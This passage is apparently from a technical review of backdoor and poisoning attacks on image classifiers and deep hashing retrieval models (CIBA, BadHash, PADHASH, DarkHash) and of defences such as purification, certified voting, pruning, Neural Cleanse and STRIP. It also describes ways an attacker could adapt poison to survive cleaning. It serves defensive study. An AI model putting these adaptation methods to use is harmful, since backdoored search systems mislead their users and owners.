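| PureGen, energy-based | 1.0 (93.0) | 1.4 (92.9) | 0.0 (87.5) |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0.0 (90.9) | 1.6 (91.0) | 0.0 (91.5) |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.0 (92.8) | 1.6 (94.6) | 0.0 (91.4) |

JPEG compression stopped these attacks about as well as the generative models did. PureVQ-GAN's advantage over JPEG is 1 to 3 points of accuracy. EPIC was the worst at both stopping attacks and preserving accuracy. It lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points and barely affected the Bullseye Polytope attack.

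The comparison shares several authors with PureGen, so it is not an independent test of the generative methods. Its references for EPIC and FrieNDs lead to unrelated papers, so it is unclear whose versions Branch and colleagues ran. They also recommend purifying test images before classifying them. If they did so here, Narcissus may have had a low success rate partly because purification removed the trigger from the queries, and the model itself might still contain a backdoor.

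They also report that purified images have a PSNR above 40 decibels, which is hard to reconcile with their design. Each of the 64 grid positions has 512 possible vectors, so the grid holds 64 × 9 = 576 bits, or 72 bytes, while the original image takes 3,072 bytes. A PSNR above 40 decibels implies a typical error below 3 brightness levels, which would be surprising after so much compression. Whether the purified images are that accurate matters for retrieval, because two similar classes may differ only in fine detail.

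*ECLIPSE* (2024) also purifies images with a diffusion model, which it trains on an enlarged version of a very small clean set. It then applies a further correction to remove leftover poison. The paper reports better results than ten other defences against indiscriminate poison, which lowers a model's accuracy in general. CIBA, BadHash and PADHASH are designed to leave ordinary searches unharmed, so these results are little evidence of how well ECLIPSE would work against them.

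### Adding noise and removing it again

Hong and colleagues add strong random noise to every training image, remove it in one step with a diffusion model that someone else trained, and train an ordinary network on the results. The noise drowns out the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model restores what a natural image would probably contain.

Diffusion models work with noisy images of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, where α falls from one stage to the next. Dividing by √α gives x + σ·noise, with

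σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The owner chooses σ, and the formula gives the matching stage of the diffusion model. On a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 typically changes brightness by about 25 of the 255 levels, more than the 16 levels that Hong and colleagues allowed the attacker.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 attack success rates in percent, with accuracy in brackets, for attackers who know the victim's architecture. In the last two rows, the attacker faces a limit on the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel.

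| Attack and training | No denoising | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 100 (93.5) | 0 (93.3) | 0 (92.7) | 1 (90.8) |
| Witches' Brew, from scratch | 65 (92.3) | 9 (86.5) | 3 (71.9) | 9 (46.0) |
| Sleeper Agent, from scratch | 35 (92.4) | 17 (86.1) | 8 (73.0) | 9.5 (47.0) |
| Witches' Brew, total limit | 71 (92.2) | 54 (86.4) | 10 (72.3) | 11 (46.7) |
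| Sleeper Agent, total limit | 40.5 (92.4) | 66.5 (84.4) | 19.5 (71.8) | 13 (46.8) |

Hong and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible in their abstract, which is true for fine-tuning at σ = 0.1. But training from scratch lowered accuracy by about 6 points at σ = 0.1 and 20 at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, accuracy fell below 50 percent, so some of the attack's remaining successes are probably ordinary mistakes.

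When networks were trained from scratch, weak denoising did little against attacks with a total limit, and Sleeper Agent became more successful. Such attacks can concentrate large changes in a few pixels, where the noise does not hide them, and the same would be true of a patch. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because weak denoising worked well against these attacks in fine-tuning, reducing the success of Bullseye Polytope from 100 to 4 percent.

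Denoising was also less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time at σ = 0.1, and its success rate fell to 10–15 percent only at σ = 0.25. This matters for hashing experiments, which often use 100 classes.

FrieNDs did slightly better than denoising at σ = 0.1 against the two attacks on networks trained from scratch. It reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew to 8 percent and Sleeper Agent to 14 percent, with accuracy above 87 percent in both cases. Denoising was clearly better against Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded in 10 percent of cases with FrieNDs.

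### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a defence works against all attacks within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has tried. An experiment shows only that the defence stopped the attacks tested.

To obtain one, Hong and colleagues train many networks, each on a copy of the training set with fresh noise added and removed. The networks then vote on the class of a query. If a statistical test shows that at least a share p of such networks would choose the winning class, and p is more than one half, the winner stays the same for any alteration of the training set smaller than

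r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2.46 for p = 0.993. If 1,000 networks all agree, the owner can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed radius is then 0.62.

That radius limits the total change across all images. Hong and colleagues measure the change to each image as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and then add up the results. The table compares 0.62 with the sizes of several attacks. The sizes for the hashing attacks are calculated from the published image scores and assume ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The figure for CIBA's patch assumes the patch changes brightness by a quarter of the full range.

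| Change | Size for one image | Poisoned images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, every value changed by 2 levels | 0.43 | 500 | 217 |
| CIFAR-10, every value changed by 16 levels | 3.5 | 500 | 1,740 |
| CIBA, faint perturbation only | 2.1 | 60 | 127 |
| CIBA, patch only | 10.4 | 60 | 624 |
| BadHash | 2.8 | not stated | |
| PADHASH | 5.6 | 65 | 365 |

Hong and colleagues say their guarantee covers changes of up to 2 brightness levels. By their own definition of distance, that seems to be true when one CIFAR-10 image is altered, but not when hundreds are. A single poisoned image from any of the hashing attacks would exceed the radius in this example. CIBA's opaque patch would exceed it by the most, but even the faint perturbations are several times too large.

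They acknowledge a very large gap between what they can certify and what current attacks achieve. Denoising stopped attacks at strengths where they could certify nothing. This could mean that stronger attacks are possible, or that a more careful proof would certify a larger radius.

They explain that the certificate also does not hold for backdoors, because the trigger changes the query. An owner could still run the vote on a query with a trigger, but a stable result would show only that small amounts of poison had not changed the answer. That answer could still be wrong, because CIBA's patch has some effect on clean models too.

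Certification also takes a lot of computing time. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. A hashing model for ImageNet100 takes Li and colleagues about 20 minutes to train, so training 1,000 of them would take about two weeks. An owner who doesn't need a certificate can get the practical protection by training a single network on one denoised copy.

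### Splitting the training set and taking a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation, a method from 2020, provides a different kind of certificate. The owner divides the training set into separate subsets, trains one classifier on each, and has them vote on the class of every query. A poisoned image can affect only the classifier trained on its subset, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a photograph of a cat, with 170 voting for "cat" and 30 for "truck". Each corrupted classifier could switch its vote from "cat" to "truck", reducing the lead by two. With 69 corrupted classifiers, "cat" would still win by 101 votes to 99, so the prediction is safe from any 69 poisoned images as long as altering an image cannot move it to another subset. If the program assigns images by their content, an altered image can affect both its old and its new subset, and the guarantee falls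 to 34 images.

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the alteration, so it covers an opaque patch as fully as a faint perturbation. The drawback is that each classifier trains on very little data. Run-off election, a 2023 refinement that also trains 250 classifiers, was about 70 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 in Hong and colleagues' tests, compared with 92 percent for an undefended network. It reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew to 10 percent and that of Sleeper Agent to 12 percent.

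Gao and colleagues' ImageNet training set is too small for this method. Splitting its 10,000 images into 250 subsets would leave only 40 images in each to cover 100 classes. With 10 subsets, each would have about 10 images of the target class, 6 of them poisoned by CIBA. All 10 models could then learn the backdoor, and the vote would not stop the attack. Random splitting gives each model fewer poisoned images, but the poisoned share of the target class stays about the same.

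PADHASH poisons a smaller share of its target class. If the subsets were fixed in advance, its 65 poisoned images on ImageNet100 could corrupt at most 65 of 250 models, and the other 185 could outvote them. However, each model would have only 520 training images, about 5 per class, and Li and colleagues warn that too many subsets would make the individual models inaccurate.

### Why the vote does not carry over to ranked lists

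Both kinds of certificate depend on counting votes for a class, so neither applies directly to hashing. Voting works for classification because many models can give exactly the same answer, but retrieval models return long lists, and two of them will rarely agree on every position.

If each model votes for the images in its top 40 and the system returns those with the most votes, a minority of poisoned models can control the results, because clean models split their votes among similar images. Suppose the database holds 1,300 cats, and 185 clean models each choose 40 of them more or less at random. The average cat gets 185 × 40/1,300 ≈ 5.7 votes. If 65 poisoned models all choose the same 40 trucks, each truck gets 65 votes, and trucks fill the whole list even though almost three quarters of the models are clean. Real clean models would agree more than this on the best cats, but their votes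 would still be split.

Averaging or voting on hash codes from several models has a different problem, because pairwise training determines only the distances between codes. One model's third bit therefore has no connection with another's. Reversing the third bit of every code in a model would leave its search results unchanged but reverse its vote on that bit.

CSQ and DPN avoid this if all the models use the same preset class codes. The models could then vote separately on each bit, and the owner could work out which bits the poisoned models might have changed. If b bits of the query's code and b′ bits of a stored image's code are uncertain, poison can change the distance between them by at most b + b′. For example, if the codes of the query, a cat and a truck each had at most 4 uncertain bits, a cat at distance 3 could move to 11 at most and a truck at distance 20 to 12 at least, so the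 cat would stay ahead. This bound might be used to certify the order of a list, but the idea is only a sketch, and every stored image would have to pass through every model.

A simpler option is for each model to vote for the most common class in its results, and for the system to return images of the winning class. The classification certificate would apply to the choice of class, but not to the order of the images. The database would also need reliable labels, which many image collections lack.

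### What cleaning might do to CIBA

The following predictions for CIBA, BadHash and PADHASH are inferences from tests on classifiers and from how the attacks work.

Cleaning would probably weaken CIBA without stopping it. If cleaning removed the faint perturbation completely but left the patch intact, t-MAP on ImageNet should fall from 74.7 percent to about 54.8 percent, the figure Gao and colleagues measured for the patch alone.

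Removing only part of the perturbation would weaken the attack less. With "yurt" as the target, t-MAP fell from 66.8 percent to 56.0, 49.4 and 41.0 percent as Gao and colleagues reduced the perturbation limit from about 8 brightness levels to 4, 2 and 1. It was 33.7 percent without any perturbation. They optimised each perturbation for its limit, so the distorted remains of a stronger one would probably help the attacker less than these did.

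JPEG compression or denoising might also weaken CIBA's patch by blurring the calculated pattern it depends on. A plain BadNets patch, which has no such pattern, had almost no effect when the labels were correct. But a purifier that preserved an image's visible content would also tend to preserve a clearly visible patch. The attacker could also still submit an undamaged patch in the query unless the owner cleaned queries too.

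Li and colleagues suggest cropping the training images, which could cut off a patch in a corner. The attacker could then move the patch to the centre, where it worked best in Gao and colleagues' tests, with a t-MAP of 83.1 percent.

Mixup would make both the patch and the perturbation fainter, which might not be enough to stop the attack. When Gao and colleagues reduced the patch to 60 percent opacity, CIBA's t-MAP for "yurt" fell to 28.6 percent with the usual perturbation limit, but stayed at 63.6 percent when they also halved that limit. Mixup's mixed labels might help more than its blended images. CutMix looks more promising because it would sometimes paste the patch onto images from other classes and sometimes cover it up.

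EPIC could detect CIBA's scattered images, since codes moved in different directions should produce different gradients. However, most of the target class is poisoned in the ImageNet experiment, and the poisoned images share the patch. A method that treats isolated images as poison might keep them and drop unusual clean images instead.

### What cleaning might do to BadHash and PADHASH

BadHash should be more vulnerable because it relies entirely on its generator's small changes, without a patch. Its typical change on ImageNet is about 1.9 brightness levels per pixel, far below the 25 levels of noise at σ = 0.1. If denoising removed these changes before training, the model would have little chance to learn the trigger, and the attacker's altered queries should have little effect.

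How natural the change looks also matters, along with its size. Some of the features BadHash adds could survive purification, because its generator is trained to make images that another network classifies as natural, and a purifier is designed to preserve whatever looks natural. Sleeper Agent, which also plants a backdoor, still succeeded in 17 percent of cases after weak denoising, about twice the rate for Witches' Brew. EPIC would probably be less effective against BadHash than denoising would, because the poisoned images all shift towards the same code and may have similar gradients.

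The prediction is most reliable for PADHASH, because Witches' Brew also works by gradient matching. Denoising at σ = 0.1 reduced the success of Witches' Brew from 65 to 9 percent, and JPEG compression reduced it from 44 to 0 percent in a separate test by Branch and colleagues. On ImageNet100, PADHASH can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, half of what Hong and colleagues allowed. Its poisoned images must produce a particular gradient, which even a small change to the pixels could disturb.

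Hashing models usually start from pre-trained networks, which could reduce how much performance they lose to denoising. Hong and colleagues tested the Witches' Brew attack on a network pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet. Denoising at σ = 0.1 lowered the attack's success from 14 to 4 percent. It also lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 84.1 percent, a smaller drop than when they trained from scratch. However, accuracy is only a rough guide to MAP, because a hashing model also has to place images at suitable distances from one another.

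An attacker who expected cleaning could calculate PADHASH's gradients on compressed or denoised copies of the poisoned images, so that the match holds after cleaning. The attacker could train BadHash's generator in the same way to make changes that survive. Hong and colleagues ask that future work test stronger attacks against their defence, and an attack adapted in this way would be a much harder test for hashing than the existing versions.

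## Defences tried on poisoned hashing models

In 2023, Gao and colleagues published tests of three defences on a hashing model poisoned with CIBA. In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported testing six defences on models backdoored with DarkHash, their own attack. These defences change how the model trains, alter the finished model or examine the queries, so the owner doesn't need to start with a clean training set.

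Most of the defences come from research on classifiers. In these tests, they usually left the backdoor working or made ordinary search results much worse. Differential privacy came closest to a useful result, cutting CIBA's t-MAP from 67 percent to below 40 percent with only a slight loss of MAP.

### Three defences against CIBA

Gao and colleagues used ImageNet, 48-bit codes and a single target class, "yurt". The table gives MAP for ordinary queries and t-MAP for queries with the trigger, both as percentages. Some entries are in words because Gao and colleagues plot those results as curves and state few values.

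| Model | MAP | t-MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.1 | 9.4 |
| CIBA, no defence | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| CIBA, pruning | falls along with t-MAP | falls along with MAP |
| CIBA, privacy noise at scale 0.01 | slightly lower | below 40 |
| CIBA, privacy noise above 0.02 | poor | backdoor removed |
| CIBA, unlearning | 41.9 | 22.7 |

Pruning removes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, because a backdoor may use neurons the model doesn't need for its normal work. The idea comes from a 2018 defence called fine-pruning. Gao and colleagues removed up to 512 neurons. MAP and t-MAP fell by similar amounts at every stage, so no setting removed the backdoor while keeping the search usable.

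This may be because CIBA's patch has some effect even on a clean model, so it probably acts on neurons that the model also uses for ordinary images. Removing dormant neurons would leave most of that effect in place. Pruning might work better against a plain square, which has no effect on a clean model, but Gao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

With differential privacy, the program calculates a gradient gᵢ for every image at each training step and shortens it if its length exceeds a bound C:

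gᵢ × min(1, C/|gᵢ|).

The defence shortens any gradient longer than a limit, C, to length C, then adds random noise before changing the weights. Gao and colleagues set C to 0.3, so a gradient of length 3 shrinks to 0.3 and one of length 0.2 stays the same.

This clipping should weaken CIBA in particular. In the earlier example with the HashNet loss, pairs that included a scattered image produced gradients about 60 times as large as pairs of untouched images, and clipping would reduce that difference. But a pairwise loss is computed from two images, and Gao and colleagues do not explain how they divided it into a gradient for each image.

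The formal guarantee of differential privacy probably contributes little to the defence. In its simplest form, it ensures that changing one training image multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. For 60 images, the limit is e^(60ε). With ε = 0.1, these limits are about 1.1 and 403, so even a strict guarantee for single images allows 60 poisoned images to change the model a great deal. Gao and colleagues report no value for ε.

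If t-MAP at a noise scale of 0.01 was close to the stated limit of 40 percent, it was still well above the clean model's 9.4 percent. CIBA's patch without the perturbation scored 33.7 percent on an undefended model, so the noise may have cancelled most of the perturbation's added effect and left the patch's own effect. Training a clean model with the same noise and testing it on triggered queries would settle this.

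The useful range of noise is also narrow. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure t-MAP, so they would have to choose the noise level by watching MAP. They could reasonably raise the noise until MAP begins to drop noticeably, which in this test might have led to a setting near 0.01.

The unlearning defence, which dates from 2021, is based on the assumption that a network learns a backdoor faster than it learns ordinary classes, so poisoned images have unusually low losses early in training. The defence sets aside the images with the lowest losses and later changes the network's weights to raise their losses. Gao and colleagues set aside five images at the 40th epoch.

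The paper does not report how many of the five images were poisoned, so the fall in t-MAP could be a result of general damage to the model. Harm to the target class alone cannot explain the loss of MAP. With 100 classes and the same number of queries for each, failing every query for the target class, yurt, would lower MAP by about 0.7 points, but it fell by 26. Repeating the test with five randomly chosen images would show how much of the effect depended on finding poisoned ones.

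Correct labels also make unlearning less precise. Raising the loss on a bird picture labelled "yurt" weakens a false association. CIBA's poisoned image does show a yurt, so raising its loss weakens the model's response to both the patch and the yurt. Under a pairwise loss, it also pushes the image's hash code away from those of other yurt images.

Results for one target class are weak evidence about others. A t-MAP of 40 percent is 30 points above the clean model's score for "yurt" but only about 1 point above its score for "tennis ball". The attack also poisoned 60 percent of the images in the target class, and these defences might do better against an attacker who controls fewer.

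### DarkHash, a backdoor without poisoned training data

DarkHash adds its backdoor to a finished hashing model by training it further on unrelated public images. The attacker uses 2,000 of them and pastes a coloured square 24 pixels wide onto 10 percent. The attacker freezes the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and trains only the later layers to minimise

J = J_ben + J_bac + λJ_tpa.

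- J_ben keeps the model's outputs for unaltered images close to those of the original model, so that ordinary searches still work.
- J_bac pulls the outputs for images with the trigger towards an anchor, which is the average output for one class of the public images.
- J_tpa, the term for neighbouring images, compares how the triggered images and the target lie relative to their neighbours. Its weight, λ, is 15.

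Suppose the anchor class is "turtle". The victim's database may contain no turtles, but queries with the trigger still get similar codes, and the system returns whichever class is nearest. The attacker submits a triggered query to find out which class that is. This gives the attacker less control than CIBA or BadHash, which let the attacker choose the target class before training.

The attack needs little data. With CSQ, ResNet50 and 64-bit codes on Pascal VOC, 100 public images gave a t-MAP of 81.0 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for 2,000. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the photographs with images of random noise, t-MAP was between 43 and 61 percent across three networks and both hashing methods, although MAP was often well below that of the normal attack.

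Even a perfect detector could not find DarkHash by inspecting the original training set, because the altered images were never in it. Purifying the images and retraining would produce a clean model, but only because the new model would replace the backdoored one. Comparing the downloaded file's checksum with one published by the original provider would expose a tampered copy, but not a backdoor that the provider had added before publication.

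On Pascal VOC with 64-bit codes, DarkHash's t-MAP was 1 to 8 points higher than BadHash's. On VGG19 and AlexNet, where the CIBA figures show no sign of a copying mistake, it was 1.5 to 6 points higher than CIBA's. Zhou and colleagues point out that the two older attacks had access to the victim's training data and DarkHash did not. But they chose DarkHash's target class after seeing the search results, which could account for part of such a small lead.

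The defences below were tested only on DarkHash, so the results apply less directly to clean-label poisoning. DarkHash does not change the convolutional layers, while training on images from CIBA or BadHash can change every layer.

### Repairing a DarkHash model

Fine-tuning trains the suspect model further on clean images to try to remove the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Pascal VOC with HashNet, CSQ and five networks. They conclude from a chart that the backdoor remained, but do not discuss the numbers or say how many clean images they used.

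The result is plausible because clean images never contain the trigger, so nothing in the training directly penalises the model for responding to it. If the model already gives those images good codes, their gradients are also small and the weights barely change. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the backdoor's position, which their attack places in the later layers' representation of the image.

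Their pruning test has more detailed results. The table gives MAP and t-MAP in percent for two ResNet50 models with 64-bit codes.

| Share pruned | HashNet, MAP | HashNet, t-MAP | CSQ, MAP | CSQ, t-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3 | 90.3 | 65.0 | 89.1 |
| 40% | 62.9 | 85.9 | 58.1 | 85.4 |
| 50% | 57.3 | 73.8 | 54.1 | 72.6 |
| 60% | 49.4 | 52.5 | 44.6 | 50.4 |
| 70% | 30.5 | 11.6 | 29.0 | 8.8 |
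| 80% | 22.2 | 6.9 | 17.7 | 3.5 |

Heavy pruning harms the backdoor more than it harms ordinary searches. At 70 percent pruning, the HashNet model loses 87 percent of its t-MAP and 53 percent of its MAP. But a search service could hardly use a model that has lost half its MAP, and at 40 percent pruning the backdoor still works almost perfectly.

The test omits the second step of fine-pruning, training the pruned model further on clean images. That training might restore some of the lost MAP without restoring the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues tested pruning and fine-tuning separately, and Gao and colleagues do not mention training after pruning.

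In the full results, removing 10 percent of the parameters from CSQ on VGG19 raised MAP from 61.1 to 69.0 percent. Pruning can occasionally help a model slightly, but a gain of nearly 8 points suggests that the score before pruning was unusually low or that the two scores came from different training runs. Small differences in MAP between the attacks may therefore not be reliable.

In the adaptive defence, the defender knows which layer contains the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues argue that removing the layer would usually break the model, because the next layer expects inputs of a particular size. They instead pruned 50 to 90 percent of the parameters in each of the last three layers, testing one layer at a time.

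Pruning a single layer worked no better. For HashNet on ResNet50, pruning half of any one of the three layers gave a MAP of 57 to 59 percent and a t-MAP of 74 to 75 percent, almost the same as in the general pruning test. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss this similarity, which is surprising because the layers should differ in how much of the backdoor they contain.

They also do not report a simpler repair, in which a defender who knows that the convolutional layers are unchanged resets the later layers to random values and retrains them on clean labelled images. This keeps every layer the same size and, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't start from the attacker's weights. The defender would have to recalculate the hash code of every image in the database, and would need enough labelled images, which rules out anyone who downloaded the model because they lacked training data.

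The same repair would be less reliable against CIBA or BadHash. Their poison can also change the convolutional layers, which would then still respond to the trigger after the reset.

### Searching for a trigger without class predictions

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class y, it looks for a small patch that makes a classifier assign clean images to that class:

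minimise loss(f((1 − m)x + mp), y) + β|m|.

Here f is the classifier, p is the patch's pattern, m marks the pixels it covers, and β sets how heavily the method penalizes large patches. If the model has a backdoor, the patch for the target class should be much smaller than the others.

The method calculates an anomaly index for each class to decide whether its patch is unusually small. The index is the absolute difference between the patch's size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such differences. A class is suspicious if its patch is small and its index is above 2.

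Suppose the patches for five classes cover 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 80, with a median of 5. The smallest patch has an index of 80/(1.4826 × 5) ≈ 10.8, so the method flags its class.

A hashing model has no output for "yurt" or "truck". A defender could replace the classification loss with the Hamming distance between the patched image's code and a code h_y that represents class y:

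minimise d(F((1 − m)x + mp), h_y) + β|m|.

CIBA designs its patch by minimising the first part, so a defender who runs this search would also find usable patches for some classes in a clean model. Their sizes might vary a lot, which would make an outlier harder to detect. If the five patches covered 40, 100, 130, 160 and 20 pixels, the smallest would have an index of only 0.9, although it is the same size as before.

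Multi-label images add another difficulty, because the attacker's target may be a combination such as "person and skis", and the defender would need a representative code for each combination. With DarkHash, the anchor may also belong to a class missing from the defender's list, in which case no search would target exactly the right code.

Zhou and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on ResNet50 models with both hashing methods and four datasets. The anomaly index never exceeded 2, so the method detected no backdoor. They do not say how they adapted it to hash codes, and they report no test on a simpler backdoor that it should catch. The result could therefore mean either that DarkHash is hard to detect or that the adapted method doesn't work on hashing models.

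STRIP, also from 2019, checks queries while the system is running. It blends each query with several clean images and gives the blends to the classifier. If the query is an ordinary cat, the predictions should change depending on whether it is blended with a bird or a house. If it contains a trigger for "truck", most of the blends should still be classified as trucks.

The method measures this with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. Entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain of one class and about 4.3 bits when it gives 20 classes equal probability. Consistently low entropy across the blends suggests a trigger.

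A hashing model produces K numbers that are not class probabilities, so it has no entropy of this kind. Zhou and colleagues found that the entropies for their backdoored ResNet50 model resembled those for a benign one, but they do not explain how they obtained class probabilities from it. Their own explanation is that retrieval has no fixed labels, which leaves entropy high for queries with and without the trigger. That would be a fault in the measurement, and it says little about how well DarkHash hides. (They score STRIP by the share of triggered queries that pass as harmless and call this the "False Alarm Rate", though it counts missed attacks.)

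Comparing the blends' hash codes would suit retrieval better. The defender would calculate the average Hamming distance between the codes and treat an unusually small value as a warning. With 64-bit codes, unrelated images might differ in around 32 bits, while blends dominated by the same trigger might differ in only a few.

Gao and colleagues' measurements on CIBA give some reason to expect this version of STRIP to work. They measured the distance between the code of a photograph containing the trigger and the code of the trigger on a black background. This distance shrank during training, so the trigger increasingly determined the code, whatever else the photograph showed. DarkHash trains triggered images towards a common anchor, which should have a similar effect. However, blending also makes the trigger fainter, and neither group reports trying this version.

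SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, to find the region of a query image that most affects the model's output, then pastes that region onto clean images. If the model then assigns many of them the same wrong class, the region probably contains a trigger.

Zhou and colleagues mainly tested SentiNet's first step. For 1,000 images with the trigger, they measured the share of the trigger's area that the highlighted region covered, and counted a detection if it exceeded a threshold between 0.3 and 0.6. The trigger occupies 576 pixels, about 1 percent of a 224 by 224 image, so the region had to cover at least 173 of those pixels at the lowest threshold. They conclude that SentiNet often missed the trigger because DarkHash spreads its influence across the whole representation.

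Finding the trigger's exact position matters less than this test implies. A real defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so they have to rely on the pasting step, which also suits retrieval quite well. They could paste the highlighted region onto ten unrelated photographs and check whether all ten searches start returning the same class. A region covering only part of the trigger might be enough, although CIBA's calculated pattern may depend on more of the patch than a plain coloured square does.

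Attacks without a patch would be much harder for SentiNet to detect. BadHash's faint changes leave no small region to cut out, and PADHASH has no trigger for any of the three methods to find. Li and colleagues did not try to inspect or repair a model poisoned with PADHASH.

### Defences designed for hashing

Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "no defense methods are specifically designed for deep hashing models". This may well be true of backdoor attacks, but not of attacks in general, because researchers had already developed defences for hashing models against adversarial queries.

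Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, use adversarial training. The program repeatedly looks for a small disturbance that does as much harm as possible to a training image's code, then adjusts the weights to keep the code near the centre of its class:

minimise over the weights, maximise over δ: d(F(x + δ), centre).

Such training might make CIBA's patch less effective before poisoning, although an opaque patch changes pixels far more than the perturbations it normally uses. It would not necessarily prevent a backdoor, because the poisoned images have correct labels. The training would pull them towards the centre of the target class like any other images, and the model could still learn to use the trigger.

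A second approach inspects the query's hash code. *Unsupervised Multi-criteria Adversarial Detection In Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) proposes three new criteria for recognising adversarial queries by their behaviour in Hamming space, because defences for classifiers that output class probabilities do not transfer easily to retrieval.

It is uncertain whether their method would detect a backdoor query. A successful backdoor places the query's code among those of genuine target images, where it may look ordinary. If it does, a detector would have to check something else, such as how the code changes when part of the query is covered. For example, if covering one corner of a photograph changed 20 bits of its code and switched the results from trucks to cats, that corner might contain a trigger.

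Gao and colleagues suggest that CIBA may have withstood the defences partly because those defences suit classification rather than retrieval. They conclude that "Backdoor defenses customized for the retrieval task should be studied in the future."
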